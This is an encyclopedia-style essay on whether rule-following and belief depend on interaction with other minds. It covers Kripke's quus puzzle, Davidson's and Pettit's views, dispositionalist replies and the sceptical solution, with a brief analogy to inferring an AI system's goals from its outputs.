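# Whether Following Rules and Holding Beliefs Require Interaction with Other Minds

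## What it is to follow a rule, to believe and to be mistaken

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns what it takes for someone to go by a standard, such as the rule for adding or the meaning of a word, in cases they have never met. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody could do this alone, and a few think that without other minds a creature could not even have beliefs. The modern discussion starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and was shaped in large part by Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which draws a sceptical argument about rules out of Wittgenstein's remarks. Donald Davidson focused on belief in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, where he held that without communication there would be nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong. Philip Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of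 Rule-Following* (2023), has argued that rule-following needs other people but simple belief does not. Simon Blackburn and others defend the view that a solitary person can follow rules. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they ask whether watching a system is enough to establish what its goals are.

Suppose a child writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 11. Her teacher, who has the rule *add 2* in mind, tells her that the last number is wrong. But if she was in fact writing down the numbers of the houses she passes on her way to school, and 11 comes after 8, she has made no mistake. Whether the 11 is an error depends on what she was trying to do, and it is hard to say which fact about her settles that, because the numbers she wrote before it fit more than one rule.

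### Rules, and the possibility of getting them wrong

A *rule*, or norm, is a standard by which an act or judgement counts as correct or incorrect. An act *accords* with a rule when it does what the rule requires, whether or not anyone is trying to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) opens with the example of someone who is following *add 2* and has reached 10. Continuing with 12, 14, 16 is correct, and continuing with 13, 19, 20 is incorrect. *Following a rule* means trying to conform to it, with the possibility of failing. A child who knows the cheer "two, four, six, eight" and writes it out in figures produces four numbers that accord with *add 2*, but she is not following that rule.

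For Pettit, a regularity serves as a rule for people who consciously aim to conform to it and who expect that more care will improve their chances without ensuring success. An air-conditioning system also keeps something within limits and can break down, but it doesn't intend to keep the room cool or have any idea that it might fail. Pettit allows that people can follow a rule without thinking, as most do when they add or call something red, because their control can be on standby. This is his reply to the objection that his account makes rule-following far too reflective. A cowboy who lets the cattle follow their noses still controls where they go, provided he would notice a stray and turn it back. Likewise, a fluent child who writes even numbers out of habit is still following the rule if an odd one would make her stop.

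People can often use a formula to check whether they are following a rule. In the Fibonacci series each number is the sum of the two before it, so anyone in doubt can do the sum. But the formula uses the notions of summing, of two and of coming before, and a person who had to define every notion before using it could never begin. Some rules must therefore be *basic* for the person following them, meaning she has no definition to consult. Pettit's examples are the rules for judging that something is a game, a tool or red. The arguments about solitude mostly concern basic rules, because the follower has nothing written down that could show her she has made a mistake.

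An *error* is a failure to meet a standard that applies to one's act or judgement. In rule-following, it is a failure to conform to the rule one is trying to follow, which is why the bungled sum contains an error and the house numbers do not. The possibility of error is part of what following a rule is. Suppose someone uses a word for a certain kind of animal, and whatever prompts her to say the word also settles whether it applies. Then she cannot misapply it. Since nothing she did would count as failing, she cannot be said to try to apply it correctly either. She has only a *disposition*, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances.

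Dispositions should be distinguished from rules because dispositions can be faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, a woman who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. If her tendency fixed what she meant by "plus", 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understood it, and anyone who corrected her would be misunderstanding her. Most people would rather say that she means addition and does it badly. That verdict requires a standard for her answers that her own tendencies do not provide, at least not in any simple way.

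The air conditioner can go wrong, but it is not aware that it can. Pettit requires that the agent be aware of this possibility. It is not obvious that only other people can make an agent aware of it. Someone who takes a pepper for a tomato finds out by biting into it, without anyone else's help. Much of the dispute between Pettit and the defenders of the solitary rule-follower is about how far the world, and one's own varying responses, can reveal the possibility of error.

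### Belief and its content

A *belief* is a state that represents things as being a certain way and can be true or false. Its *content* is the way it represents things as being. Two beliefs about the same thing can differ in content. In an example Davidson took from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves up a maple and the dog barks at the oak, which happens to be the oldest tree in sight. The belief that the cat went up the oak differs from the belief that it went up the oldest tree in sight, since a person could easily hold one while doubting the other.

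The world can accord with a belief or fail to, much as an act can accord with a rule or fail to. If the cat is on the mat, that accords with the belief that it is there and makes the belief true; if the cat is on the roof, it does not. Intentions work the same way, since staying at home fails to accord with an intention to go to the theatre. An argument that no fact settles which rule a person follows therefore threatens to show that no fact settles what she believes. Paul Boghossian pointed out that Kripke's sceptical arguments rely only on features of content, so they should apply to anything that has content, whether a sentence or a thought. Pettit's position, however, depends on one difference between rules and beliefs, which is that people try to follow rules but don't usually try to believe things.

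On the *functionalist* account, a belief is a state whose role is to guide action together with desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a person flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Pettit adopts this account, citing the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and applies it to a pigeon that trainers have conditioned to peck for food at triangular doors. The bird comes to respond to new triangular doors, whatever else varies about them, and each time it believes of the door in front of it that it is triangular. Pettit would say the same of a simple robot built to do what the pigeon does. On this account, if the bird pecks at a square door in poor light and gets no food, it has a false belief, even though it has no notion of falsehood.

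Davidson's condition in "Rational Animals" is stricter than Pettit's: a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so grasps that what it takes to be true may be false. He allowed that a creature without this concept might discriminate colours and shapes, learn from what happens to it, and respond to new stimuli as it had come to respond to old ones. So he and Pettit need not disagree about anything the pigeon does. Some of their disagreement may be over the word "belief", but not all of it can be, because Davidson also had a reason that concerns content. He could find nothing in the dog's behaviour to show whether its belief was about "that oak" or "the oldest tree in sight", and he did not see how it could have a definite belief without such a difference. Pettit replies implicitly when he says that the pigeon believes the door to be triangular or to have "some equivalent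 property". On that view a simple creature's beliefs are coarser than the sentences people use to report them.

Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief is also ambiguous. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), distinguishes a demanding sense of having the concept, which requires being able to attribute false beliefs to other people, from a modest sense, which requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Psychologists have usually dated the ability to attribute false beliefs to about age four, well after children start to talk about what they want and think.

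### Three ways of depending on others

The claim that belief or rule-following depends on other people can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each. The *causal claim* is that creatures like us in fact acquire belief or rule-following through others. For example, children learn to count from adults who correct them, which psychologists can check. The *constitutive claim* is that without interaction there would be no belief or rule-following at all, whatever went on in the creature's brain. Davidson made this claim when he wrote, "The possibility of thought comes with company." The *evidential claim* is that an observer cannot find out which belief, rule or goal a creature has without interacting with it. For example, a teacher cannot tell from the page alone whether a child is adding 2 or writing out the cheer, so she has to ask for the next number.

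None of these claims implies another by itself. Most people learn to swim from somebody, but a person who worked it out alone in a lake would still be swimming. To get from a causal claim about belief to the constitutive one, a philosopher has to add that no other route could lead to the same state. Pettit takes a step of this kind. He describes how imaginary creatures, otherwise like human beings, would come to follow rules by acting together and teaching one another. He then suggests that human rule-following consists in the same practice, asking what else it could be. The strength of this argument depends on whether a rival account is available. The constitutive claim doesn't imply the causal one either. Nobody can be a chess champion without opponents, but a champion may have learned the game from a book. Similarly, interaction could be necessary for belief without being what taught anyone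 to believe.

An evidential claim about beliefs supports neither a causal claim nor a constitutive one. A doctor often cannot find out where it hurts without pressing and asking, but the pain was there before the doctor came, and other people need not have caused it. The evidential claim also does not follow from either of the other two. Someone on the shore can see that a person is swimming, no matter who taught her. And even if only creatures who talk to each other had beliefs, an observer behind a one-way mirror might still learn what two people believe by listening to them, without joining in.

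Davidson is usually taken to have held interpretationism, which would carry an argument from what counts as evidence of belief to what belief is. Roskies describes it as the view that a creature has beliefs and desires in virtue of being interpretable, and that the best interpretation of its behaviour fixes which ones it has. If so, a limit on the beliefs and desires an ideal interpreter could find is a limit on those the creature has. Roskies suspects Davidson of confusing the question of what shows that a creature has a belief with the question of what having one consists in. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* likewise traces several of his conclusions about the mind to his habit of asking what belief is from the standpoint of a radical interpreter, someone who works out a creature's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson did not think every justified interpretation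 was correct. He wrote that an onlooker ignorant of engineering might be justified in supposing that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane, but would be wrong. Presumably the verdict of a better-informed interpreter counts, which leaves open how well informed the interpreter must be and whether watching would ever be enough.

### What counts as interaction

"Interaction" can also mean several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudine Verheggen distinguishes communitarian views from interpersonalist ones. On a communitarian view, having a first language depends on meaning by one's words what the members of some community mean by them. An interpersonalist view requires only that one has used some of one's words to communicate with others. A single partner would be enough, and the partner need not speak the same way. Davidson imagined a world with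 two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, and saw no reason why they should not come to understand each other.

Being interpretable by someone is a much weaker condition, since it requires no meeting. Consider an *isolated agent*, a creature that has never interacted with another mind. A visitor, had one come, might still have been able to make good sense of its behaviour. A philosopher who says that belief requires an interpreter has to say whether a possible interpreter is enough. If so, the isolated agent may well have beliefs.

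A theory can also treat a castaway who talked with other people for twenty years before the shipwreck quite differently from someone who has always been alone. Davidson held that his own standards of reasoning would not have existed without a history of communication, but that he now had to rely on them himself, with no further standard to appeal to. On this view, it seems the castaway can still have thoughts. The castaway's case is harder to explain for anyone who ties correctness to agreement with a community, particularly if the community has died out or changed its ways since the shipwreck.

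Arguments that thought requires interaction often rely on a link between thought and language, and philosophers disagree about which explains the other. On what Boghossian calls the Sellarsian view, after Wilfrid Sellars, linguistic meaning explains the content of thoughts, so if meaning requires other speakers, thought does too. On the Gricean view, after Paul Grice, the content of thoughts explains linguistic meaning, so a solitary thinker could still be possible even if language were entirely social. Davidson held that neither is more basic than the other.

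The table gives the main positions on these questions. "Kripke's Wittgenstein" is the usual name for a view that Kripke presented without clearly endorsing. Davidson was unsure that Wittgenstein held it either, and remarked that perhaps nobody did. Pettit names Blackburn and Jody Azzouni as defenders of private rule-following.

| Position | Belief without interaction | Rule-following without interaction | Interaction at issue |
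|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's Wittgenstein | The puzzle about rules extends to the content of beliefs | Others can say that someone follows a rule only by comparing her answers with a community's | Membership of a community |
| Davidson | Impossible | Meaning requires an interpreter, though speaking may not be a matter of following rules | Exchange in language with at least one other person |
| Pettit | Possible, as in the pigeon | Conceivable but unlikely | Joint action, with teaching and learning |
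| Defenders of the solitary rule-follower (Blackburn, Azzouni) | Possible | Possible | None |

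## Why past behaviour does not settle which rule someone follows

The child's 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both *add 2* and the cheer. A longer list would decide between these two, but however long the list, other rules would match every number on it and differ on the numbers that follow. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that several incompatible hypotheses fit the same evidence. The same problem arises when developers infer an AI system's goals from its outputs.

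Wittgenstein noticed a further difficulty, which remains even when someone has stated the rule. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004. The teacher objects that he was supposed to do the same thing each time. The pupil may answer that he did, because he took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If the teacher explains what she meant by "the same", he may interpret her explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein stated the paradox in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*: "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule." But then every course of action can also be made out to conflict with the rule, and it means nothing to say that someone follows or breaks it.

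Wittgenstein did not accept this result. He said that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. According to Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, most of Kripke's early readers complained that he had neglected these remarks. They thought Wittgenstein wanted to expose a mistaken assumption behind the paradox, whereas Kripke had given him a sceptical problem to solve. Kripke did not claim that his reading was accurate. Other philosophers soon took up his problem for its own sake, because even someone who agrees that grasping a rule is not interpreting it may wonder what makes one way of applying it correct.

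### 68 + 57

Suppose Jones has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic then tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. According to the sceptic, Jones has always used "plus" for a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer Jones has given so far, such as 12 for 5 + 7, is correct on either function. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but denies that Jones's word "plus" used to stand for plus. Kripke had her raise the doubt about the past because she needs words with settled meanings to state it. Once stated, the doubt also applies to the present, since if nothing about Jones made it true yesterday that she meant plus, nothing makes it true today. It applies to other words too. Kripke's second example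 is "tabair", which applies to any table that isn't at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. Someone who has never been to the Eiffel Tower may have applied "table" to all the right things while meaning tabair.

Kripke agreed that nobody could sincerely believe the sceptic's hypothesis. But the hypothesis is not contradictory, so if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false.

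The obvious candidate for what settles Jones's meaning is an instruction she once gave herself, perhaps that x + y is always greater than either x or y, without exception, which rules out 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. Blackburn (1984) points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* that Jones may have understood "exception" in a bent way as well. An image or a feeling that came to her as she added is no better, because she would have to take the image one way rather than another, and a feeling doesn't tell her what to say about new numbers. Nor does it help that plus is the simpler hypothesis, because people don't work out what they mean by looking for the simplest theory of what they have said. Jones knows straight away that 125 fits what she meant by "plus", and it is hard to see how she could if her meaning depended on which hypothesis was simpler.

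Philosophers disagree about whether the sceptic is attacking Jones's knowledge of what she means or the existence of any fact about what she means. Sceptics about our knowledge of the past usually say that our evidence is too poor, but Kripke's sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the puzzle must therefore be about existence, because if Jones can survey all the facts and still not find one that makes "plus" mean addition, there is no such fact. Alexander Miller agrees, and regards the sceptic's questions about knowledge as a dramatic device that the argument could do without.

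Hannah Ginsborg thinks that the questions about knowledge are essential to the sceptic's challenge. She reads the sceptic as first challenging Jones's confidence that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of "plus". If Jones doesn't know this, she doesn't understand the word, and if she doesn't understand it, she means nothing by it. So Ginsborg's sceptic also ends by denying that there are facts about meaning. The dispute is over how the sceptic reaches that conclusion, which affects what would count as an answer. Ginsborg holds that Jones can know that 125 fits her earlier answers without knowing what, if anything, she meant by "plus" when she gave them. If so, answering the sceptic doesn't require saying what her meaning consisted in. Miller thinks that this answers neither version of the challenge. The stipulation that Jones has all the facts about herself seems to favour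 Boghossian and Miller, because it would be an odd way to raise doubts about her knowledge.

### What an answer must do

Kripke set two conditions on any fact offered to the sceptic. The fact must pick out addition, and not quus or any other function that agrees with addition up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *extensionality condition*. The fact must also show why Jones should say 125, given what she meant, so that her answer is more than a guess that comes naturally to her. This is the *normativity condition*.

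Hardly anyone disputes the extensionality condition. Blackburn says that without a difference between correct and incorrect uses, a word would be mere noise. The normativity condition is harder to pin down. Some philosophers take it to mean that Jones is obliged to say 125. Others, such as Martin Kusch, take it to mean that the state of meaning addition must guide her, so that she can cite it as her reason. Crispin Wright takes it to be about knowledge. He thinks an acceptable answer must explain how people can say what they mean without inferring it, even though what they mean has to fit what they go on to say in situations they have never considered.

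It also matters whether the question is about words or thoughts. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, argues that the demand for guidance applies only to words. People normally use a word with its meaning intentionally, so it makes sense to ask what guides them. But intentional action requires a mind that already represents things, so the representing cannot all be intentional action. Boghossian (1989) had argued similarly that nobody can try to conform to a rule without having thoughts, so thoughts cannot in general get their content from rule-following. If this is right, an account of simple belief has less to explain than an account of rule-following. Pettit's pigeon isn't trying to apply the notion of a triangle correctly, so a theory of its belief needn't give the pigeon a reason, but it must still explain why the belief is about triangular doors rather than doors that are triangular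 until next Tuesday and square after that.

### Whether dispositions supply the fact

Jones had never added 68 and 57, but it was already true yesterday that she would have said 125 if asked. So perhaps what she means depends on her dispositions as well as on what she has done. On the simplest version of this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. If that is right, she didn't mean quus as Kripke first defined it. Many theories of meaning and content are of this kind. Boghossian includes causal theories, on which a mental symbol stands for whatever property a person is disposed to apply it to.

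Blackburn adds that someone who followed a bent rule would usually differ from other people well before the bend. He imagines a foreman who tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and then four, he may object at once, because he can't carry four bricks. So Jones's wider dispositions can rule out many hypotheses that her past sums leave open. Kripke raised three objections to the view.

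**Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give any answer when asked to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every number Jones could ever take in and gives 5 beyond that. All her dispositions, as well as all her past answers, then fit both functions.

Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions aren't limited in this way. A brittle glass would break if struck in any of infinitely many places, including on a rock on Alpha Centauri. Even if the glass would decay on the journey, nobody concludes that it isn't brittle enough to break there. Blackburn suggests that the answer that accords with Jones's meaning is the one she would accept if she repeated, often enough, procedures she is disposed to use, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often. The sceptic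 might say that perhaps Jones takes 3 and 5 to make 8 only when they aren't part of some gigantic calculation. But the sceptic might as well say that the glass is only "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except on some unobserved occasion. This doubt applies to all reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it is no more of a problem for meaning than for brittleness.

In 1989 Boghossian was also unconvinced by Kripke's objection. He wrote that nobody knows everything that would be true if there were ideal gases, but we do know that their volume would vary inversely with pressure. So we may be able to say what Jones would do under ideal conditions without knowing everything about those conditions. However, he cautioned that a tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if conditions were ideal for it.

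Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, returned to the subject and gave finitude a much larger part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers Blackburn by arguing that the two cases differ. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical structure it has here, and that structure would make it break. Jones couldn't add the enormous numbers as she is, and would need, say, a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to become world champion.

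A defender of Blackburn might say that Jones doesn't need a larger brain, since adding long numbers takes no more skill than adding short ones. She would only need time, paper and the patience to go on column by column. But an objection in the encyclopedia, that using a procedure is already following a rule, applies here too. Jones's dispositions show that she does what the ordinary procedure requires in every column she could reach, but a procedure that changes at some column she will never reach requires exactly the same of her in those columns. To say that she would be repeating the ordinary one, Blackburn needs a reason that doesn't assume she is following it. There is such a reason in the case of the glass, because the same structure explains its breaking in both places. It is less clear what the reason would be for Jones, so Boghossian's argument seems stronger here. He concludes only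 that if natural facts alone fix what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate, not that people mean nothing.

Smith always forgets to carry, so she is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19. On the simplest version of dispositionalism, that makes her answer correct. To say that she has made a mistake, the dispositionalist has to discount some of her dispositions without first assuming that she means addition.

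Blackburn suggests looking at the dispositions related to the faulty one. People are disposed to withdraw answers as well as to give them. If Smith counted two piles of nineteen coins and got 38, she might take back her answer of 28, which would be some reason to say that she meant addition all along. In Verheggen's collection, Henry Jackman similarly argues that Kripke was wrong to tie the meaning of each word to a single disposition, and that a theory can allow for mistakes if it holds that all of a person's dispositions together fix her meanings. Blackburn uses two calculating machines to illustrate the difficulty. One was meant to add but has a hardware fault, and the other was designed to produce exactly the answers that the faulty one gives. They may be physically identical, and only their makers' intentions determine which one is malfunctioning. Smith has no designer, so if her answer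 of 28 is a mistake, either the rest of her dispositions or something else must make it one.

Jared Warren (2020) proposes that the rule a person follows depends on how she stably responds in normal situations, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or distracted and has the chance to check. Miller and Sultanescu reply that Jones might give the sum in every such situation and still be wrong each time, if she meant some other function. To exclude this, Warren would have to say that people mean addition in normal situations, which is what he set out to explain. Andrea Guardo asks why only the dispositions free of what we call mistakes should fix meaning, when the larger set that includes the mistakes is just as real. Reiland suspects that this question was behind the problem of error from the start. The question is fair, but Blackburn has at least the beginning of an answer, because Smith herself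 is ready to correct the 28.

Kripke's remaining objection concerns normativity. Dispositions concern what Jones will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. If she means addition, she should answer 125 to 68 + 57 if she wants to be faithful to what she meant, but she may not, since she may be tired or careless. Blackburn accepts this. He thinks only dispositions can determine which function she means, but that they can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule one adopted earlier. Boghossian no longer relies on Kripke's objection, and in 2015 he replaced it with another. He argued that Jones is disposed to say 125 because she means addition, so her meaning addition can't be the same thing as that disposition, since nothing explains itself.

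### Whether meaning is normative

Kripke's objection from normativity assumes that facts about meaning are facts about what people ought to do. Many philosophers now reject this, among them Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and, since 2005, Boghossian. They agree that words have conditions of correct application, so that "blue" applies to the sky on a clear day and not to a ripe tomato. But they deny that this by itself tells anyone what to do. Suppose a man calls a red car blue to mislead the police. He has applied the word incorrectly, and he may have done wrong by lying, but he hasn't failed in any duty that comes from the word's meaning. He relies on that meaning for the lie to work.

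Daniel Whiting disagrees. He holds that people who mean something by a word are permitted to apply it correctly and obliged not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can outweigh both the permission and the obligation. So he could say that the liar breaks an obligation to get something the liar wants more. Verheggen takes a middle position. She thinks facts about meaning bear on what people should do only given their aims, but that they do so essentially. By contrast, the fact that it is raining gives someone a reason to take an umbrella only if she happens to want to stay dry.

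Boghossian's 1989 paper is often cited for the view that meaning is normative, but he has since said that this is a misreading. In that paper, he used "normativity" as "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. If normativity is only this, the objection from normativity adds little to the objection from error, since both make the point that a person can be disposed to use a word incorrectly.

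People who argue that belief or rule-following depends on other people often begin from correctness and error, so it matters which notion of correctness they need. A belief can be false, or a word misapplied, as long as there are conditions under which it would be correct, and both sides of the dispute accept that there are. Rule-following in Pettit's sense also requires that the person try to conform. If she fails, she fails at something she set out to do, so she has a reason to correct herself whether or not meaning itself imposes duties. Only an argument that derives obligations from meaning alone depends on Whiting being right.

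### How far the puzzle reaches

Kripke shows that a record of past answers doesn't determine which rule someone follows. Any finite record fits infinitely many functions, and nobody in the dispute denies this. His argument that a person's dispositions don't determine the rule either is strong but more open to question. It depends on how one describes what a finite person would do in circumstances she could never be in, and on whether her own corrections can show which of her answers are mistakes.

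Kripke doesn't establish that nobody means anything. He called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and offered a solution based on when members of a community are prepared to say that someone means addition. Other philosophers think that some fact about Jones does settle what he means, and that Kripke dismissed this kind of fact too quickly or didn't consider it. David Lewis (1983) argued that some properties are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be what people mean. On his view, someone who adds large numbers as they added small ones is going on in the same way, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

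Another possibility is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke thought this desperate. He found such a state mysterious, and couldn't see how any state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Boghossian replied in 1989 that Kripke needed to argue that something is wrong with such states, and hadn't. Boghossian accepted facts about content that can't be reduced to other facts, and he saw no obvious objection in this view to a language that only one person speaks.

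The puzzle also applies to people who live among others. Kripke describes one person's answers, thoughts and dispositions, but if Jones has neighbours, their answers and dispositions are finite too. Blackburn points out that no community is disposed to add numbers that are too large for all of its members. If having finite answers and dispositions leaves it open whether Jones means plus or some function that differs from it only for such numbers, the same is true of everyone she could ask. Wright (1984) similarly wrote that, if the question is whether there are objective facts about meaning, the community "ultimately fares no better" than someone with a private language. A philosopher who thinks other people would help Jones therefore has to say what they contribute besides more answers of the same kind.

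## Agreement with a community as the standard of correctness

Kripke's account of what other people contribute begins by accepting the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about Jones or her neighbours makes it true that she means plus. A *straight* solution to the puzzle would find such a fact. Kripke instead offers a *sceptical* solution, which he compares to David Hume's treatment of causes. Hume held that nobody observes one event making another happen. People see events of one kind regularly follow events of another, come to expect this, and talk of causes. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, describes Hume as holding that such talk projects an attitude onto the world and doesn't report a fact. According to Kripke's Wittgenstein, talk of meaning works in a similar way, so Jones's neighbours are entitled to say that she means plus, although they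 are not reporting a fact about her.

### What gives people the right to say that Jones means plus

Philosophers often explain what a sentence means by saying what would make it true. "It is raining" is true if rain is falling, and someone indoors may say it when she sees wet paving stones. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up explanations of this kind for all sentences, not only those about meaning. He asks instead when people assert a sentence and how doing so is useful to them.

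Jones's neighbours say she means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the easy ones. A wrong answer need not count against her if she seems to have made a mistake while following her neighbours' procedure, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 would. The practice is useful because people need to know whose answers they can rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to buy five apples and needs a grocer who is inclined to count as she does.

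People say that if Jones means addition, she will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. This makes it sound as if her meaning produces the answer. Kripke instead emphasizes the contrapositive, on which others will stop saying that she means addition if she keeps giving answers like 5.

Miller's *What is the Sceptical Solution?* (2020) explains why, for someone who has always been alone, there is no difference between being right and seeming right. A solitary Jones could say "125 is correct" whenever she felt confident in answering 125, but she could say "125 seems correct to me" in the same circumstances. If she has neighbours, their confidence determines when "125 is correct" can be said, and hers determines when "125 seems correct to Jones" can be said, so one can be justified when the other is not. Kripke concludes that talk of meaning doesn't apply to an individual "considered in isolation",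 who need not be physically alone.

Martin Kusch defends Kripke's Wittgenstein in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). The last step of his argument is that the assertion conditions people actually use rule out private rule-following. The conclusion therefore depends on a description of how people talk. If people were willing to say that someone isolated all her life means something by her words, Kripke's Wittgenstein could not appeal to a deeper theory of meaning to correct them.

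The account requires very little interaction. Somebody must be able to compare Jones's answers with other people's, but nobody has to have taught her. She doesn't have to use words as her neighbours do, although Davidson and Verheggen think Kripke requires this. Miller's counterexample is Mrs Malaprop, a character Davidson borrowed from Sheridan. She says "epitaph" when she means *epithet*. Others can say that she means *epithet* as long as she uses the word the way they would if they were disposed to say that it means *epithet*. If Miller is right, the sceptical solution is compatible with an interpersonalist view like Davidson's.

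Kripke holds that whether it is ever appropriate to say that someone follows a rule depends on the community. This is close to a constitutive claim, but he refuses to say what following a rule consists in, because that would be a straight solution. He makes no causal claim, since he isn't explaining how anyone learned to add.

### A community as finite as its members

Kripke anticipated the objection that a community's answers and dispositions are as finite as Jones's. He considered the theory that the value of "plus" for any two numbers is defined as the value nearly everyone would give, and said this would be a community-wide version of dispositionalism, with at least some of the same faults. The sceptical solution doesn't claim that the neighbours' agreement makes 125 the right answer, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Miller complains that several readers, including Paul Horwich,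 have attributed to Kripke a theory much like the one he rejected.

Wright revived the objection by applying the sceptic's argument to the sceptical solution itself. The solution depends on the claim that English speakers connect the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" with agreement in answers. The sceptic can ask whether this was true of them yesterday, just as he asked what Jones meant by "plus". Perhaps they connected the sentence with agreement until the end of the year and with disagreement after that. If no fact rules this out, there are no facts about conditions of assertion either, and Kripke's case against private rule-following loses its premises. Wright concludes that the sceptic's argument, once accepted, cannot be contained.

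Miller thinks Wright has misunderstood Kripke's conditions of assertion. On his reading, they are just the circumstances in which people are disposed to say a sentence, not rules that speakers must have grasped or evidence that something makes the sentence true. An observer could record these circumstances without knowing what anyone meant, much as she could record which calls a flock of birds makes when a hawk appears.

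This seems an effective reply to Wright, but it has a serious drawback, because we can't tell from a list of the occasions on which people utter a sentence when they were right to utter it.

### Whether the account needs the facts it denies

Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller have argued that an account like Kripke's presupposes what it denies. The argument is easiest to follow for an *error theory*, on which every statement that someone means something is false. J. L. Mackie thought that all moral judgements were false but that some were worth keeping because they help people cooperate. An error theorist about meaning might similarly say that "Jones means addition" is false, but that people ought to assert it only when her answers agree with theirs. However, this is itself a rule, which people either comply with or don't. On an error theory, there are no facts about whether anyone complies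 with any rule, so the theory can't explain what the useful practice is.

Most commentators take Kripke's Wittgenstein to be a *non-factualist*, who thinks that sentences about meaning don't try to state facts and so are not false. To say that Jones means addition might be to welcome her among the people whose sums one trusts. But sentences that state no facts can still be used correctly or incorrectly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", which is correct if he plans to write one. A sceptic can suggest that, from some future date, it will be correct only if he plans to write a novel. If some fact about Glenn or his community rules this out, there are facts of the kind the non-factualist denies. Otherwise, the sentence has no definite use. A non-factualist about morality avoids this difficulty because she can take facts about meaning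 for granted.

Wright reached a similar result by an argument about truth. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there is no fact about what "snow is white" means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. The same goes for any sentence the sceptic uses to state his conclusion. Kripke's Wittgenstein replies that to call a statement true is only to affirm it. This reply lets people go on using the word "true" but leaves unexplained what would make their use of it correct.

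Allan Gibbard, who treats claims about meaning as expressing plans, defended himself against Hattiangadi by comparing meaning with goodness. Someone may think that being good consists in being pleasurable, and also that saying so expresses approval of pleasure. On this view, goodness consists in a natural property, but the claim that it does is not a claim of natural science. Meaning could be like this too. This reply may work for Gibbard, but it wouldn't help Kripke's Wittgenstein, who accepts that meaning does not consist in anything.

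Miller looks for help in Blackburn's *quasi-realism* about ethics. Without assuming moral facts, Blackburn starts with moral attitudes and tries to earn the right to call some of them true, roughly those that would survive every improvement in a person's moral outlook. Similarly, one might start with the neighbours' trust in Jones and work towards a notion of truth for "Jones means addition". But Blackburn can rely on one standard, that of an admirable outlook, to construct another, whereas Miller, to answer Wright, had to describe conditions of assertion without using any standard. The quasi-realist about meaning must therefore derive correctness from a record of who says what and when, which Miller compares to conjuring something out of nothing. He calls this the most pressing problem for the sceptical solution, and nobody seems to have solved it.

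George Wilson avoided this problem in the 1990s by arguing that the sceptical solution is compatible with facts about meaning. On his reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact of the kind the sceptic was looking for makes Jones mean addition, but does not conclude that she means nothing. The sceptic's target is what Wilson calls *classical realism*, on which Jones must have picked out a property or function in advance and then stipulated that it is the standard for using her word correctly. Wilson agrees that nobody can do this without already having a language. But it may still be a fact that Jones means addition, as long as we accept that what people mean "gets settled only over the course of time".

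On this reading the sceptical solution doesn't contradict itself, since it never denies that there are facts about correctness. But critics have found other faults in it. Michael Kremer argues that it is liable to collapse into subjectivism. If Jones's meaning is still being settled when she is asked for 68 + 57, her answer may help to settle it, and then it is unclear how the answer could be wrong. Miller argues that the sceptic can ask the same questions about Wilson's new facts as about the old ones. Verheggen thinks that Wilson rejected too little, because the paradox comes from letting anything, whether an abstract property or a feature of the world, set the standard for a word if we consider that thing apart from how we describe it.

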